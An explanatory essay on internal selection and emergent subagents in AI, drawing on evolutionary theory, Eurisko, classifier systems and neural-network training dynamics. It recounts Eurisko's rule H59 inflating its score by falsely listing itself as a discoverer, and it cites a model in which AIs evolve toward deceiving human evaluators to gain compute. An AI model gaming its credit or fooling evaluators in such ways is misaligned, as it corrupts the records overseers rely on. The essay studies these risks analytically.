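# Internal selection and emergent subagents inside a single AI process

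## What would it mean for selection to happen inside a single AI process?

Internal selection is a process in which parts of one system gain or lose influence over what the whole system does, depending on their effects. In an AI, a part might be a small circuit in a neural network, a specialized module, a rule in a program or a habit of reasoning. Biologists have long studied a similar process among the genes and cells of a single organism. For AI, the worry is that internal selection could produce parts whose behavior increases their own influence instead of serving the whole system.

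One argument holds that the worry about Darwinian competition cannot arise in a single AI. It starts from a world with many AIs, where such competition is easy to picture. Developers copy the systems that do well and drop the others, and the survivors pass on their traits. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population of this kind, in which AIs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. In the model, if fooling the human evaluators gets a system more computing power than its real ability alone would, the population evolves toward both ability and deception.

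Suppose there is one AI instead of a population, and it runs as a tightly coupled process, meaning a single computation whose parts share parameters, memory or a training signal and constantly affect one another. No circuit inside it reproduces. Darwinian selection requires a population of reproducing units, so on this argument it can't happen inside such an AI.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whose powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence. A world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine could be one. Bostrom listed as an advantage that a singleton could keep a population off harmful evolutionary paths by changing which traits succeed.

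This is not enough to support the exemption argument. Bostrom wrote that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, and a machine singleton might even run evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. It counts as a singleton because it has power over internal threats, which it would not need if such threats were impossible. The exemption therefore has to rest on the architectural claim that a single coupled computation contains nothing for selection to act on. Testing that claim requires some knowledge of how such computations arise.

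### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions, arranged in successive layers. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and they largely determine how it responds to any input. The language model Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but uses only 23.4 billion at a time because it sends each piece of text through a few of its many "expert" modules.

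Training sets these numbers automatically, using a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a network might have one parameter, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right output is 6 and the parameter starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to the parameter is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves the parameter from 1 to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64.

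Training a large network adjusts billions of parameters at once, using slopes that all come from the same loss. This shared gradient is the main technical reason to doubt that parts of a network could work against one another, because no part has a loss of its own.

Language models first learn in this way to predict text. Beam learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and needs no example answer to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the update makes the better attempts more probable. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts earn 1 for succeeding and the other six earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives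 each success a score of +1.73 and each failure a score of −0.58. If all eight succeed, each scores zero and the task has no effect on the model. Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts over four weeks to train Beam.

### The conditions for selection, applied to one network

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) put Darwin's scheme into three conditions: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. (Later versions, including Lewontin's own, require only that the trait be heritable.) The conditions don't require genes, and Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to whole populations. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth are under selection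 if one divides faster.

Variation is easy to find inside a language model. The model chooses its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can follow different cognitive patterns (computations that influence its actions in some contexts). For example, it might work through the arithmetic in one attempt and copy the user's suggestion in another. Differential success is just as easy to find, since some attempts receive more reward than others. There is also a kind of scarcity, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one. When one answer becomes more likely, the combined probability of the others falls.

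Inheritance is harder, and here the exemption argument has some force. A pattern has no offspring, but it does persist, because the parameters that produce it carry over from one update to the next except where the gradient changes them. Is persistence enough? Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, discussed a similar problem, in which a population has two types, nobody reproduces, and one type dies faster of disease. The mix of types changes, but Godfrey-Smith thought it largely right to say that such culling is only a part of natural selection.

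Training can also make a pattern more common. A pattern that once guided one answer in a hundred can come to guide ninety-nine, including answers to new problems. The pattern spreads without reproducing, and the standard lists of conditions for selection have no obvious place for this. In *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, Farzulla (2026) distinguished three reasons a configuration may stay common: it reproduces quickly, it survives well once it has appeared, or some other process keeps recreating it. Farzulla warned that calling all three "fitness" after the fact is circular. In a network, training is the process that recreates configurations. Farzulla added that the types being tracked need not be agents, and that one type can gain share from another without reproduction.

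Godfrey-Smith also points out that selection does not require random variation. It can act on changes that already tend toward improvement, but it may then explain less of the outcome. Gradient descent is about as directed as a source of change can be, so selection could occur inside a network and still account for little of what the network becomes.

### Two equations

The simplest model of two competing patterns is the replicator equation. Let p be the share of actions that pattern A guides, let pattern B guide the rest, and let r_A and r_B be the average rewards they earn. Then

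dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

Suppose A guides 1% of actions and B guides the rest, and A earns a reward of 0.6 while B earns 0.5. If p is A's share of actions, its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), grow at a constant rate equal to the reward difference, here 0.1 per unit of time. They rise from about −4.6 to zero, where A guides half of all actions, after about 46 time units, and reach +4.6, where A guides 99%, after about 92.

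A's share grows slowly at first, by about a tenth of a percentage point per time unit, but by 2.5 points per unit at the halfway mark. After 20 units A is still at only 7%, so an observer might well dismiss it. A pattern that starts at exactly zero stays there, however high its reward would have been, because selection can only spread patterns that occur. The length of a time unit depends on the learning rate. The example also keeps rewards fixed, while in real training they may change. In the variant that Reflection derived for reinforcement learning, rare behaviors spread even more slowly at first because the model seldom tries them.

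The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, is more general. It tracks the average of any trait z across a population:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is relative success, the factor by which each member's share grows or shrinks, with an average of one. The covariance is the selection term, which measures the change from shifting weight among members that stay the same. The second term, transmission, measures the effect of changes in the members themselves. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally common and activate some internal feature at strengths 2 and 4, for an average of 3. If an update raises the second kind to 60% of answers, selection adds 0.2 to the average. If the same update also weakens the feature by 0.5 in every answer, transmission subtracts 0.5, and the average falls to 2.7 even though selection favored the feature.

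Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived this equation for a single language model under reinforcement learning. Their population consists of pairs of a prompt and an answer, and w is a pair's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero for a trait that is visible in the answer, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model gives it. It may not be zero for a trait inside the network, since training can change how the network represents the same concept. To avoid this problem, they measured 15 internal features at the twelfth layer of a small model and trained only the later layers. Over three runs of 20 updates, the selection term predicted the step-by-step changes with a correlation of 0.98.

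That is a close match, but it does not show that competition is taking place, because the Price equation is an accounting identity that fits every learning method. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, used it to put natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian updating into one form, and stressed that the equation assumes nothing about what the values are or how they change. It applies even without a population. As the variants converge on one point, the covariances shrink and the statistical slopes become ordinary gradients, leaving an update to a single list of parameters. Soubki and colleagues tested whether they could estimate the equation's terms from a limited sample of answers, and they could.

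*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proposes a useful standard for comparing models from fields that share formulas. Two models may be the same object under different names, a theorem may carry solutions from one to the other, or they may only look alike. Similar form is never enough to establish either of the first two relationships. A language model's answers easily meet this standard because their probabilities shift and the Price equation describes the shift exactly. Circuits have no probabilities and no fixed total to divide among them, so without further argument, the phrase "population of circuits" describes only a resemblance.

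There is also some choice about what to count. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, proved that a description in terms of individuals and a description in terms of groups can contain the same information. Suppose a group has two individuals of type A and two of type B, and each A leaves three copies and each B five. We can record the numbers 3 and 5, or we can record that the group left 16 copies, of which 37.5% were A. Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other. Similarly, we can describe a network as a contest among patterns or as one system that is getting better at its task. The contest description is not more revealing just because it is possible.

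### What differential success leaves out

Even if the more successful patterns in a network spread, they would not necessarily build up adaptations the way lineages of animals built up eyes. Yudkowsky (2007) made this point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, responding to the technologist Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. Metzger argued that limited resources and competing actors that can pass on characteristics were enough to produce selection pressure, and Yudkowsky asked how much pressure they would produce.

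Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off children, but a child company resembles its parent only loosely. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, at most four generations of selection can accumulate. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations and for another to then build on it. Stars that burn longer are more likely to be visible tonight, so the visible stars are a selected set. But stars don't pass on their long lives to other stars, and nobody expects to find complex machinery inside them that keeps them burning.

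Yudkowsky's full list of requirements begins with entities that replicate and that vary substantially in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce, with a persistent correlation between the two. Characteristics must pass down faithfully over many generations, and new members must frequently make up a large part of the population. All of this must hold through many iterations.

A network in training meets some of these conditions well. Parameters that an update leaves alone carry over exactly, each batch brings new attempts, and there are many updates. But nothing replicates in the strict sense, and it is doubtful that traits stay correlated with reward. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, features initially associated with correct answers generally rose and those associated with wrong answers generally fell, but both leveled off within about three to five updates. The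 model's accuracy kept improving after that, so something other than selection on those features drove the later improvement. The experiment covered only 15 features in one small model, but its result is what one would expect if correlations with reward in a network are often short-lived.

Yudkowsky also observes that a gene that saves its whole species from extinction does not become more common within it, because selection in the Price equation depends on success relative to others. Much the same is true under GRPO, where a pattern that appears in all eight attempts and makes them all succeed gets no boost, because no attempt beats the average.

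Yudkowsky also argued that the complexity in a corporation comes mostly from human intelligence. People propose elaborate designs, and bankruptcy removes some of them, which adds only a few bits of information. In a neural network, gradient descent takes the place of the designers. It can build intricate circuits without the circuits having to compete with each other.

This limits both the exemption argument and the alarm about internal evolution. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can matter a lot without building anything complex. If a mutation in one self-replicating machine breaks the circuit that makes it stop copying itself, one round of selection is enough for a disaster. Similarly, a troublesome pattern in an AI would not have to evolve step by step inside the network, because ordinary training could produce it whole and selection would only have to spread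 it.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of internal selection often slide between four claims of very different strength.

**Parts compete for influence.** This requires only that some patterns gain at the expense of others because of their effects. There is good evidence that this happens in language models. Soubki and colleagues gave a small model multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, wrong hints ended up having almost no effect. Following the hint competed with other ways of choosing an answer, and it won when it was rewarded often enough. The result gives no evidence that the habit itself did anything to bring this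 about.

**A pattern reinforces itself.** The pattern's presence makes its own continuation or growth more likely. This doesn't require a goal; a rut in a dirt road deepens because wheels follow it. Self-reinforcement is also different from spreading by earning more reward. If two patterns earn the same reward, neither gains on the other under the replicator equation, but the simulations in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggest that learning can entrench whichever of two equally rewarded behaviors the model started with. Evidence that a pattern spread because it earned more reward therefore does not show that it reinforces itself.

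**A part optimizes.** It searches among options for those that score well by some measure. A chess program's move-search routine does this without competing with anything or spreading, while a reflex can win every contest for influence without searching at all. Yudkowsky's term "optimization daemon" fits this sense because it refers to an optimizer that arises when another process optimizes a system hard. *Physics of RL* also discusses optimization in this sense, in considering when training favors reasoning about reward over behaviors that happen to earn it.

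**A part pursues a goal of its own against the whole.** Only this claim describes a subagent in conflict with the system around it. The evidence would have to show a part that keeps steering toward the same outcome as circumstances change, even when that outcome reduces the whole system's reward. Damage to the whole is not enough. Lewontin described cancer as selection among cells, in which fast-dividing types crowd out normal ones. A tumor can kill the body without searching for anything or representing any aim. Finding an optimizer inside a network is not enough either, because the optimizer may be doing the job that the rest of the system needs done.

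## Have the rules inside a single program ever worked for themselves?

According to Douglas Lenat, who developed the AI program Eurisko at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, one of the program's rules raised its own score almost to the maximum by listing itself as a discoverer of valuable ideas. In programs made of explicit rules, each rule has a name and a score, so an observer can see which rule gained influence and how. These programs can't show what happens in a neural network, whose parts don't have names or scores.

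### How Eurisko scored its rules

Eurisko searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games, and for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good concepts. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, explains that it stored each concept and heuristic as a record with labeled slots. A slot called Worth held a score from 0 to 1000. For example, the energy gun in a space-battle game started with a Worth of 500. Its Worth fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armor made a ship immune to the gun.

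When several heuristics applied to a task, Eurisko favored those with a higher score, called Worth, other things being equal. One heuristic was to try generalizing any operator that had often succeeded. Heuristics counted as operators, so a successful one could become the parent of modified copies. Lewontin's conditions for selection fit Eurisko more easily than they fit a neural network, because Eurisko's heuristics varied, some did better than others, and copies kept most of their parent's code.

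*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981), a log of a run in March of that year, shows how the program kept track of credit. Tasks had a field named CreditTo, which listed the rules behind them. One rule, H1, had code that wrote its own name into that field and set the task's priority by averaging H1's Worth with the Worth of the concept under study. If this was a simple average, a rule with a Worth of 900 that proposed work on a concept with a Worth of 500 would give the task a priority of 700, while a rule with a Worth of 300 would give it 400.

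Mutation could change which rule got credit. H1-2, a modified copy of H1, still had its parent's name in the line of code that assigned credit, so the tasks it proposed were credited to H1. A later mutation produced a rule whose code named H1-2. Mutation could also overwrite a rule's score, called its Worth, and in one copy of H1 it cut the score from 705 to 291. None of these changes helped the rule that carried them, but they show that credit and scores were ordinary data that Eurisko's search could alter.

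### The rule that took credit

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created. Its Worth quickly reached 999, and Lenat was excited but could not see what made the rule so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This looks like a self-reinforcing pattern. Credit raised H59's Worth, a higher Worth gave it precedence over other applicable rules, and precedence would have given it more chances to claim credit. This loop is inferred from the scoring system, and Lenat did not measure it. There is no sign that H59 searched for ways to raise its score, or that it would have found another way if this one had stopped working. It did one thing, which the scoring system happened to reward. Eurisko as a whole did the searching, by trying out many rules and keeping those that scored well.

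Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard in it. The eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, an early case of central control over a program's parts.

Lenat also intervened by hand while Eurisko was designing fleets for the war game Traveller. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones that were understandable and appealing. He took 60% of the credit for the tournament win that followed and gave Eurisko 40%. Because he regularly removed bad rules before they could do much damage, it is hard to say how common rules like H59 would have become without supervision.

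Eurisko caught some bad rules without help. In one case, it replaced an AND with an OR in the preliminary test for whether a rule named H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this looser test much more often but was not actually relevant any more often. Eurisko detected this from its records, deleted the new version and created rules against similar changes. In another case, a new heuristic called for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. It was itself machine-made, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

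H59 seems importantly different from the loosened version of H12. Both took up Eurisko's attention without producing anything useful, but accurate records revealed the loosened rule's failure. H59 put false entries into the records, so the more closely Eurisko followed them, the more it favored H59.

The story rests on Lenat's word. He gave H59 a single paragraph and did not print its code. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, told nearly the same story and added that some mutant heuristics did little except trigger themselves in an infinite loop. But Johnson was a journalist who relied on Lenat, so his account is not independent confirmation. The 1981 log shows rules writing names into the credit field, which makes the mechanism more believable, but it does not record the event itself.

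The story used to be nearly impossible to check because Lenat kept the source code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, White_Flame described finding it in November 2023 among old Stanford files that had been password-protected until Lenat's death. In *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, has since published a version that runs on modern computers. New runs could show how often credit-taking rules arise, even if H59 never reappears.

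### Rules that pay each other

In Eurisko, a rule could gain credit by writing its name in the right place. John Holland's classifier systems, which date from 1976, use simple if-then rules, called classifiers, that read messages and post new ones. Each classifier has a strength, which works much like a bank balance, and it has to give up some of that strength to gain influence. A genetic algorithm copies and recombines the strong rules and discards weak ones.

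The hard part is credit assignment, or working out how much each rule contributed to a result. A reward may arrive long after the rule that made it possible has acted. Holland's solution, the bucket brigade, passes strength backward from rule to rule:

1. Rules that match the current messages bid a fraction of their strength for the right to act. (In many versions, more specific rules bid more.)
2. The winners act and pay their bids to the rules whose messages they responded to.
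3. When the environment gives a reward, it goes to the rules that are active at that moment.

Suppose a robot arm has two rules. Reach moves the arm toward a cup, and Grab then closes the hand, which earns a reward of 50. Both rules start with a strength of 100 and bid 10% of it. On the first trial, Reach pays 10 to act. That 10 leaves the system because Reach responded to a message from the environment. Grab pays 10 to Reach and collects the reward. Reach ends the trial with 100 and Grab with 140.

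| Trials completed | Strength of Reach | Strength of Grab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 111 | 208 |
| 20 | 343 | 451 |
| 35 | 451 | 490 |

Both rules approach a strength of 500, where a bid of 10% equals the income of 50. Reach ends up as strong as Grab, even though it never receives a reward from the environment. One weakness is that Reach needs 35 trials to become as strong as Grab does in 20, and each further link in the chain adds more delay.

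The third step also allows free riders. A rule named Idle could respond to the same message as Grab and do nothing useful. If every active rule receives the full reward, Idle also approaches a strength of 500. Splitting the reward doesn't solve the problem. With nine such rules alongside Grab, each of the ten receives 5 and settles at a strength of 50. The genetic algorithm selects only by strength, so it is as likely to discard Grab as any of the idle rules. If it discards Grab, none of the remaining rules receives a reward.

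Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg identified a related conflict in *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* (1989). Rules in a chain have to cooperate to earn a reward, but the genetic algorithm makes them compete for places in the population. It can therefore break up a chain by replacing one of the chain's weaker rules with copies of a stronger one.

Some rules succeed because they are too general. Suppose a robot enters a red corridor and a blue corridor equally often. Turning left earns 100 in the red corridor and nothing in the blue one, where turning right earns 30. A general rule that always turns left earns 50 on average, so its strength approaches 500 and it bids 50. A specialist rule that turns right in the blue corridor can reach a strength of only 300, so it bids at most 30. The general rule therefore outbids the specialist in the blue corridor, where it turns left and earns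 nothing. The robot averages 50 per corridor, when it could average 65 by turning right in the blue one.

Tim Kovacs, who analyzed such cases around 2000, called these rules strong over-generals. They depend on unequal rewards. If the right turn in the blue corridor also earned 100, the specialist rule for that corridor could reach a strength of 1,000 and would win. A specialist for the red corridor would also help, because it would outbid the general rule there and stop it from collecting the reward. Until one appears, the strength that the general rule gains in the red corridor lets it control the blue one. This competition for influence harms the program as a whole, and it requires neither false credit nor a goal.

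In Wilson's later system, XCS (1995), the genetic algorithm scores a rule by how accurately it predicts its payoff, not by how large the payoff is. The general rule in the example predicts 50 but always receives either 100 or nothing, so it scores lower than the blue-corridor specialist, which correctly predicts 30. XCS still uses predicted payoffs to choose actions, but a rule can no longer survive just by being present when large rewards arrive.

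### Baum's market for control

Eric Baum took the economic idea further in the Hayek machine, developed between 1996 and 2000 and named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It consists of small programs, which Baum called agents, that bid against each other at each step. The highest bidder buys the current state of the world from its previous owner. It may then change that state, keeps any reward that results, and sells the state in the next auction. Agents that make money produce mutated offspring, while those that run out of money disappear.

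Two rules are supposed to keep this competition useful: everything always has an owner, and agents can't create money. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum presented the resulting market as a way to give each agent an incentive to improve the whole system's performance.

Suppose one agent pays 20 for a pile of blocks, moves a block into a better position and sells the pile for 30. The buyer finishes the job and collects a reward of 50. The agents make profits of 10 and 20, which together equal the reward minus the 20 the first agent paid for the pile. An agent that buys the half-finished pile for 30 and changes nothing has no reason to expect more than 30 for it, and one that knocks the pile over will have to sell at a loss.

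Baum argued that classifier systems had trouble because they break these rules. When many rules act at once and all get rewarded, no rule owns the outcome, and a rule can profit without adding value, as Idle does in the robot-arm example. If the system also pays the full reward to each active rule, it creates money, and total profit can grow without the work improving.

Baum and Igor Durdanovic tested the market in a simulated world of colored blocks, where the task was to build a copy of a target stack. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), they started with random programs and ended with collections that solved almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods could handle stacks of at most 8 blocks. The system also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

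So internal selection can benefit the system it happens in. Agents in the Hayek machine competed, reproduced and died, and the machine became more capable as a result. But this relied on accounts that the agents could not edit. Ownership of the blocks would not have stopped a rule like H59, which altered the records. The market also ties an agent's profit only to the reward, so agents that found a way to collect the reward without building the stack would prosper.

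### Shared memory without a shared goal

All of these programs had a score that was supposed to reflect useful work. Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, had no such score, and its self-copying programs soon evolved into parasites that lacked the copying code and ran their neighbors' instead. But Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand, so Tierra could not show whether replication would arise on its own.

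In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested this by starting with random bytes. Their main experiment used a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them into one 128-byte tape, ran the tape and split it again, without rewarding any program for anything. Code and data shared the same tape, so a running program could overwrite itself or its partner.

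In about 40% of runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Replicators still appeared when the researchers turned off random mutation, because programs kept rewriting themselves and one another. Once a piece of code happened to copy itself over its partner, both copies could do the same to other programs, so replication accelerated. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas particularly emphasizes mergers, in which small pieces of code that already copy themselves combine into larger replicators.

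The replicators spread because copying was possible and nothing removed the copies. They had no goal and no score to cheat on. Selection among pieces of code therefore requires neither a common objective nor a designer who sets up a competition. Removing the scoring system would have stopped H59 from earning credit, but it would not have prevented this kind of takeover in a program whose parts could write to one another's memory.

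The experiment differs from a tightly coupled AI, though, because its designers divided the memory into equal slots and paired them at random, which guaranteed a large population of comparable units from the start. The programming language also mattered. Replicators also arose in several other languages, but none appeared in the runs with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even though people can write a SUBLEQ replicator by hand. In those runs, shared memory that every program could overwrite was not enough, because random code also needed a realistic chance of producing a way to copy itself.

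## Do the parts of a network compete when one gradient trains them all?

In Eurisko and in Holland's classifier systems, rules could gain influence without doing anything useful. In Eurisko, H59 wrote its name into the record used to assign credit. In a classifier system, Idle gained credit because it happened to be active when a reward arrived. Neither way of gaining credit would work in a neural network under ordinary training, which calculates how much each part contributed.

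### The argument from the shared gradient

Backpropagation does this calculation. It works backward through the layers from the shared loss to find the slope, or derivative, for each parameter.

If a circuit pushes the output in the wrong direction, weakening it lowers the loss, so gradient descent weakens it. If a circuit is active but makes no difference, as Idle was, its derivative is zero and gradient descent doesn't strengthen it. A circuit can't falsify its stored credit, because the program stores none and recalculates credit at every step. It also can't copy itself, because an update only changes the values of existing parameters. On this argument, a part can gain influence only by reducing the whole network's error, so a network trained by a single gradient should contain no parts that work for themselves.

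Most of this is right, but it doesn't rule out competition between the parts of a network. Two parts that reduce the same error can interfere with each other, because once one has removed the error, the other has nothing left to reduce.

### Two parts and one error

A small model makes this easier to see. It is only an illustration, and real networks are far more complicated. Suppose a network should output 1 and has two parts with strengths w1 and w2. Each unit of strength adds c1 or c2 to the output, so c measures how effective a part is. The loss is

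L = ½(1 − c1·w1 − c2·w2)²

and the expression in brackets is the remaining error, r.

Each strength is the square of a trained weight, a. (A signal passing through a circuit usually goes through at least two multiplications, one on the way in and one on the way out, and a square is the simplest way to represent this.) The slope of the loss with respect to a_i is −2·c_i·a_i·r, so gradient descent in very small steps changes a_i at a rate of 2·c_i·a_i·r. Since w_i is the square of a_i, it changes at 2·a_i times that rate:

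dw_i/dt = 4·c_i·w_i·r

A part therefore grows faster if it is more effective, if it is already strong, or if the network still has a large error. Suppose c1 is 2, c2 is 1 and both strengths start at 0.01. Part one grows at twice the percentage rate of part two, so when part two's strength has grown by a factor of x, part one's has grown by a factor of x². The error reaches zero when 0.02x² + 0.01x = 1, so x is about 6.8. Part one ends with a strength of 0.466 and part two with 0.068. Part one's share of the output rises from two-thirds to about 93%.

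Part two was useful the whole time. It stopped growing because part one had removed most of the error that part two could have helped with. If p is part one's share of the total strength, the same equations give

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × 4r(c1 − c2)

This is the replicator equation, with 4·c_i·r in place of each pattern's average reward. Calling circuits a "population" is generally only an analogy, but in this model the match is exact, even though nothing reproduces. The remaining error is the scarce resource, and selection stops when no error is left.

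The more effective part does not always win, because a head start also counts:

| Starting strength of part one | Starting strength of part two | Part one's share of the final output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 27% |

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the model, this adds −2λ·w_i to the rate at which each strength changes, where λ sets the amount of decay. If λ is 0.1, part one stops changing when the error r is 0.025, which is just enough to offset its decay. Part two is half as effective, so the same error offsets only half of its decay, and it shrinks toward zero by about 10% per time unit.

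With weight decay, a head start for part two only delays this outcome. If part two takes over first, it stops growing at an error of 0.05. Part one can still grow at that error, so it eventually displaces part two. This result depends on the strengths being squares of the trained weights. If the strengths were the trained weights themselves, weight decay would leave part two with 20% of the output.

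Suppose part one in the model shares the network with a harmful part, whose c is −1, and both start at 0.01. The harmful part shrinks, as expected from the shared-gradient argument, but only to about 0.0014. By then part one has grown enough to cancel its effect, so the error is zero and the gradient no longer acts on either part. Weight decay would remove what remains of the harmful part.

### Rival circles in modular addition

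Competition of this kind is hard to observe in most networks because researchers don't know in advance what the rival circuits will look like. An exception is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can solve the problem by placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles. With 59 numbers, there are 29 different circles it could use. Counting from 0 to 58 goes around the first circle once, the second twice, and so on. The number of turns is the circle's frequency. Because 59 is prime, every circle gives each number its own place, so none is inherently better than the others.

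In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on this task and tracked all 29 circles. The networks stored each number as a list of 128 trainable values, which started random and so contained a faint trace of every frequency. After 30,000 training steps with strong weight decay, only three to five frequencies usually remained.

A frequency's initial strength was the best predictor of its survival. Across 10 sets of starting values, with 50 training runs each, the correlation between initial strength and survival rate was 0.85. When the researchers made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used initial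 strength and early growth separated the frequencies that survived from those that didn't with 83.8% accuracy.

"Survival of the fittest" is a slightly misleading name for this result, because the circles were equally good solutions and the fitness the researchers measured was mostly a head start. The competition also depended on limited resources. Networks that used more values to represent each number kept more circles. Without weight decay, every frequency survived, and the network failed to generalize to sums it had not seen.

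Ecologists model predators and prey with the Lotka-Volterra equations, in which the growth of one species depends partly on the product of two population sizes. Ding and colleagues fitted equations of this type to the first 1,000 steps of training. The fit looked nearly perfect, but the equations had so many adjustable terms that their errors quickly built up when the researchers used them to predict a whole trajectory. A simpler version without the products worked better:

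dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij·x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the strength of frequency i, and α_ij measures how frequency j affects the growth of frequency i. Most of these coefficients could be set to zero. Some of the rest were negative, which indicates competition, and others were positive, which indicates cooperation.

Unlike the replicator equation, this one allows a frequency to come back from zero, because the constant b_i and the other frequencies can raise it. Something similar happened when the researchers erased all but one frequency before training. Some of the others came back, and the network ended up with four circles.

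The surviving circles also depended on each other. A trained network could no longer do the task when the researchers removed all but one circle. With two circles it still made large errors, but with three its loss was close to zero.

In the two-part model, equally effective parts keep the same ratio of strengths forever. A head start matters more if a signal goes through three multiplications, so that a part's strength is the cube of a trained weight. A part that starts eight times as strong then grows at twice the percentage rate, and its lead keeps widening. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect inside single neurons. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies and ends up with one. They proved that the remaining frequency is the one with the best combination of initial size and alignment between the neuron's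 input and output weights.

Their analysis shows that when the starting weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron don't affect each other early in training. Each grows at its own pace, and one gets big before the others. In experiments that trained the network on only three-quarters of the possible sums, weight decay later removed what was left of the others.

He and colleagues used 23 numbers and 512 neurons, and although each neuron kept only one frequency, all 11 possible frequencies survived somewhere in the network. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the noise largely cancels when the network adds up the outputs of many neurons with different frequencies and alignments. So competition within neurons produced a useful division of labor between them.

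### Cheaper circuits win

The circles were rival versions of one solution. Networks can also contain circuits that solve a problem in fundamentally different ways, and weight decay can then favor one of them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explained grokking this way in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones, and only much later learns to solve the new ones too.

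They proposed that such a network contains a memorizing circuit that develops quickly and a generalizing circuit that develops slowly. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Both circuits get the training examples right, but weight decay penalizes large weights, so the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other. This resembles the two-part model with weight decay, where the less effective part loses despite its head start.

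Varma and colleagues built a simplified simulation in which each circuit's strength was the product of two trained numbers. It produced grokking when the generalizing circuit developed more slowly than the other circuit but was more efficient. When the two circuits developed equally fast, the network generalized right away, and when the generalizing circuit was less efficient, it never took over. Their analysis also showed that the less efficient circuit may disappear or persist at a lower strength, depending on how the size of the weights a circuit needs grows with its strength.

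The theory's more surprising prediction is that a network that has already learned to generalize should lose the ability if its training continues on a small enough dataset. Memorizing requires larger weights with every additional example, while a general method needs the same weights for any number of examples. Below some critical number of examples, memorizing should therefore need smaller weights than the general method. The researchers trained networks on every possible sum in modular addition with 113 numbers, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums dropped sharply to almost zero. As the theory predicted, the amount of weight decay hardly affected the result.

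They called this "ungrokking", and it matters for the shared-gradient argument because the generalizing circuit already answered every example in the smaller dataset correctly. It still lost to a circuit that was far less useful for addition in general, because that circuit fitted those particular examples with smaller weights.

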